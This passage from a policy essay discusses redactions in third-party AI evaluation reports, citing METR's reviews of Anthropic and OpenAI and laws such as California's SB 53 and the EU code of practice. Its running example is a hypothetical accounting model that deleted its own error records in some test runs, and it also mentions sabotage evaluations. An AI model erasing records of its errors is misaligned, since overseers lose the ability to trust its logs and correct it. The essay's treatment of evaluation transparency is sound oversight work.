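The number of chips was an easy case because readers didn't need it to judge the risk. It would be harder if the developer had trained the accounting model with a new method that rewarded short, tidy logs. Competitors would like to know about the method because it makes models cheaper to run, but readers would need to know about it too, because it best explains why the model deleted its error records. Reuters reported that such overlaps between commercially sensitive and safety-relevant information can lead to arguments and redactions.

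If the developer cuts the passage about the method, readers can't tell whether the retraining dealt with the cause. But the evaluator could write, "We know why the model deleted the entries. The cause was in its training, and the developer has not removed it." This tells customers what matters most while giving competitors very little. A statement like this could probably settle many disputes about secrets, because it explains what the secret implies without revealing it.

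METR's assessment of Anthropic is harder, because the question was how quickly AI was speeding up AI research. One of its main conclusions was that METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from increasing. A bottleneck might be a shortage of computing power for experiments, for example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

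This cut matters more than most because the conclusion is about something METR did not find. Such a conclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it, and readers can't judge the search without knowing which bottlenecks METR considered and how it measured them. METR also found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it, so the remedy that works for the accounting model may not work here.

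Anthropic says it made the cuts because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, but the same details would help outsiders decide whether governments or companies should slow down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods from rivals, so the public can't tell how much of each cut was for safety.

In this case, the cuts may have made the acceleration look weaker. Mowshowitz argues that the public information alone could suggest a smaller speed-up, and reads METR as implying that the unpublished evidence for acceleration is stronger. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

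Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". So the published part of the report was informative enough for a reader to draw a serious conclusion. But Cotra had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If METR's conclusion depends on redacted evidence, other researchers can't spot mistakes in the reasoning or learn how to reach such a conclusion themselves, for this model or the next.

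### Ways to make cuts less harmful

The simplest remedy is to mark every cut where it occurs and give the reason. Readers who see "[training method removed: commercial secret]" know roughly what is missing. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato listed the cuts in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. That list revealed nothing confidential, and it would have been more useful in the report itself.

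Marking a cut doesn't show how much it matters. A missing line might contain a supplier's name or the strongest evidence against the model. The evaluator can therefore state whether the cuts affect its conclusion, as METR now does, but it must have read the missing text to do so. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR received an unredacted draft of an internal review by an Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

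METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But companies had removed several interesting details that METR did not consider important enough to mention, although they supported its main claims. METR called this a subjective judgement and recommended clearer standards for what future assessors should disclose. Readers should therefore take such a statement to mean that METR stood by its conclusions, not that companies cut very little.

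The most useful version also tells readers which way to revise their opinion. Suppose the accounting model's evaluator ran a second scenario, in which the snapshot deleted error records in 60 of 200 runs, and the developer cut the result because the scenario used a confidential product. Readers would see the published rate of 12% but not the 30% from the second scenario. "The cuts affect our conclusion" leaves them unsure whether to worry more or less. "The missing evidence made us more concerned" corrects most of the false impression without identifying the product. METR did this for Anthropic's monitoring in October. Contracts should require such a statement in every report. If it is optional, readers can't tell whether an evaluator left it out because the cuts were harmless or because it didn't want to annoy the developer.

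An evaluator and a developer may still disagree about whether something is a secret. An arbitrator could read the disputed passage privately and decide, much as a judge can inspect a confidential document before ruling on whether the other side may see it. In the accounting example, an arbitrator would quickly reject the claim that "24 of 200 runs" was a trade secret but accept that the number of chips was one. For the training method, the arbitrator could order the evaluator to replace the details with a sentence about what they implied.

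Arbitration has drawbacks too. It gives one more person access to the secrets, and most people who understand AI training well enough to judge these disputes have worked for a developer or an evaluator. A developer could also use it to delay a report until after the launch. The contract could prevent that by setting a deadline of perhaps ten days, after which the evaluator may publish the report with the disputed passage marked as missing. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral authority for disputes over access, and the same body could handle disputes over cuts.

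Their plan for tiered reports also reduces the harm, because an oversight body would receive the full report even if the public did not. A developer would then have a harder time using a claim of secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding, since someone with authority over evaluators would read both versions.

Kalkar and colleagues also want a verification record to describe exactly what a finding covers. Among other things, it would list the version tested, the permitted and excluded uses, the outside tools and data that affect the results, the safeguards examined, and anything the evaluator did not review. The finding would not automatically apply to a new version or a different use. For the accounting model, the record would show that the evaluator had tested a snapshot and had not examined the retraining. This information is rarely secret, and it would have answered many of the questions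 the Claude Opus 4 card left readers with.

Such a record should supplement a signed public report rather than replace one, and the plan depends on an oversight body with the staff and security to handle the full version. In the meantime, Mowshowitz, crediting Kelsey Piper with the idea, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. That could work for one very important report, but Congress could hardly do it for every system card.

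### Who publishes the examiner's words under the new laws

Most of the new American laws on AI evaluation concern whether a company must hire an evaluator or who counts as one, but they do much less to make sure the public can read the evaluator's report.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer writes all of this, so it could reduce an outside group's strongest warning to a few words, or mention the group without repeating the warning.

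But SB 53 does limit how developers make cuts. They may redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each cut and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban could deter a developer from claiming without evidence that retraining had solved a dangerous problem, although putting an accurate sentence in an appendix probably wouldn't violate it.

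Under Illinois's SB 315, developers will publish a summary of each yearly audit. The audits will make it harder for developers to avoid outside examination altogether, but readers of a summary, like readers of a system card, won't be able to see what the developer left out. The best way to improve the law would be to require the auditor to write or approve the summary.

Under California's SB 813, evaluators can earn state recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but a developer can avoid having findings to publish by not hiring an evaluator. According to Kalkar and colleagues, another bill, AB 1405, sets up a state register that AI auditors must join by 2029. Recognition and registration could help readers decide whether to trust a signed report if they are able to see it.

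The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would go further and require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. A licence that only the government could revoke could give evaluators some independence from the companies. But neither the licence nor the timetable would guarantee that evaluators could publish, so Congress would also need to decide who releases the results and what a developer may cut.

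The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to protecting evaluators' own words. Developers that sign it agree to send a safety report on each of their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them. They also agree to include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, for example by linking to them, in a way that respects confidentiality and lets the evaluators control the publication of their findings. Including a report doesn't imply that the developer endorses it, so the developer has less reason to demand changes to passages it dislikes.

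The public, however, gets only a summary of the developer's report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Existing confidentiality agreements still apply under the code, so if an evaluator signed a contract like those OpenAI excerpted in 2025, the developer might have no report it was free to link to.
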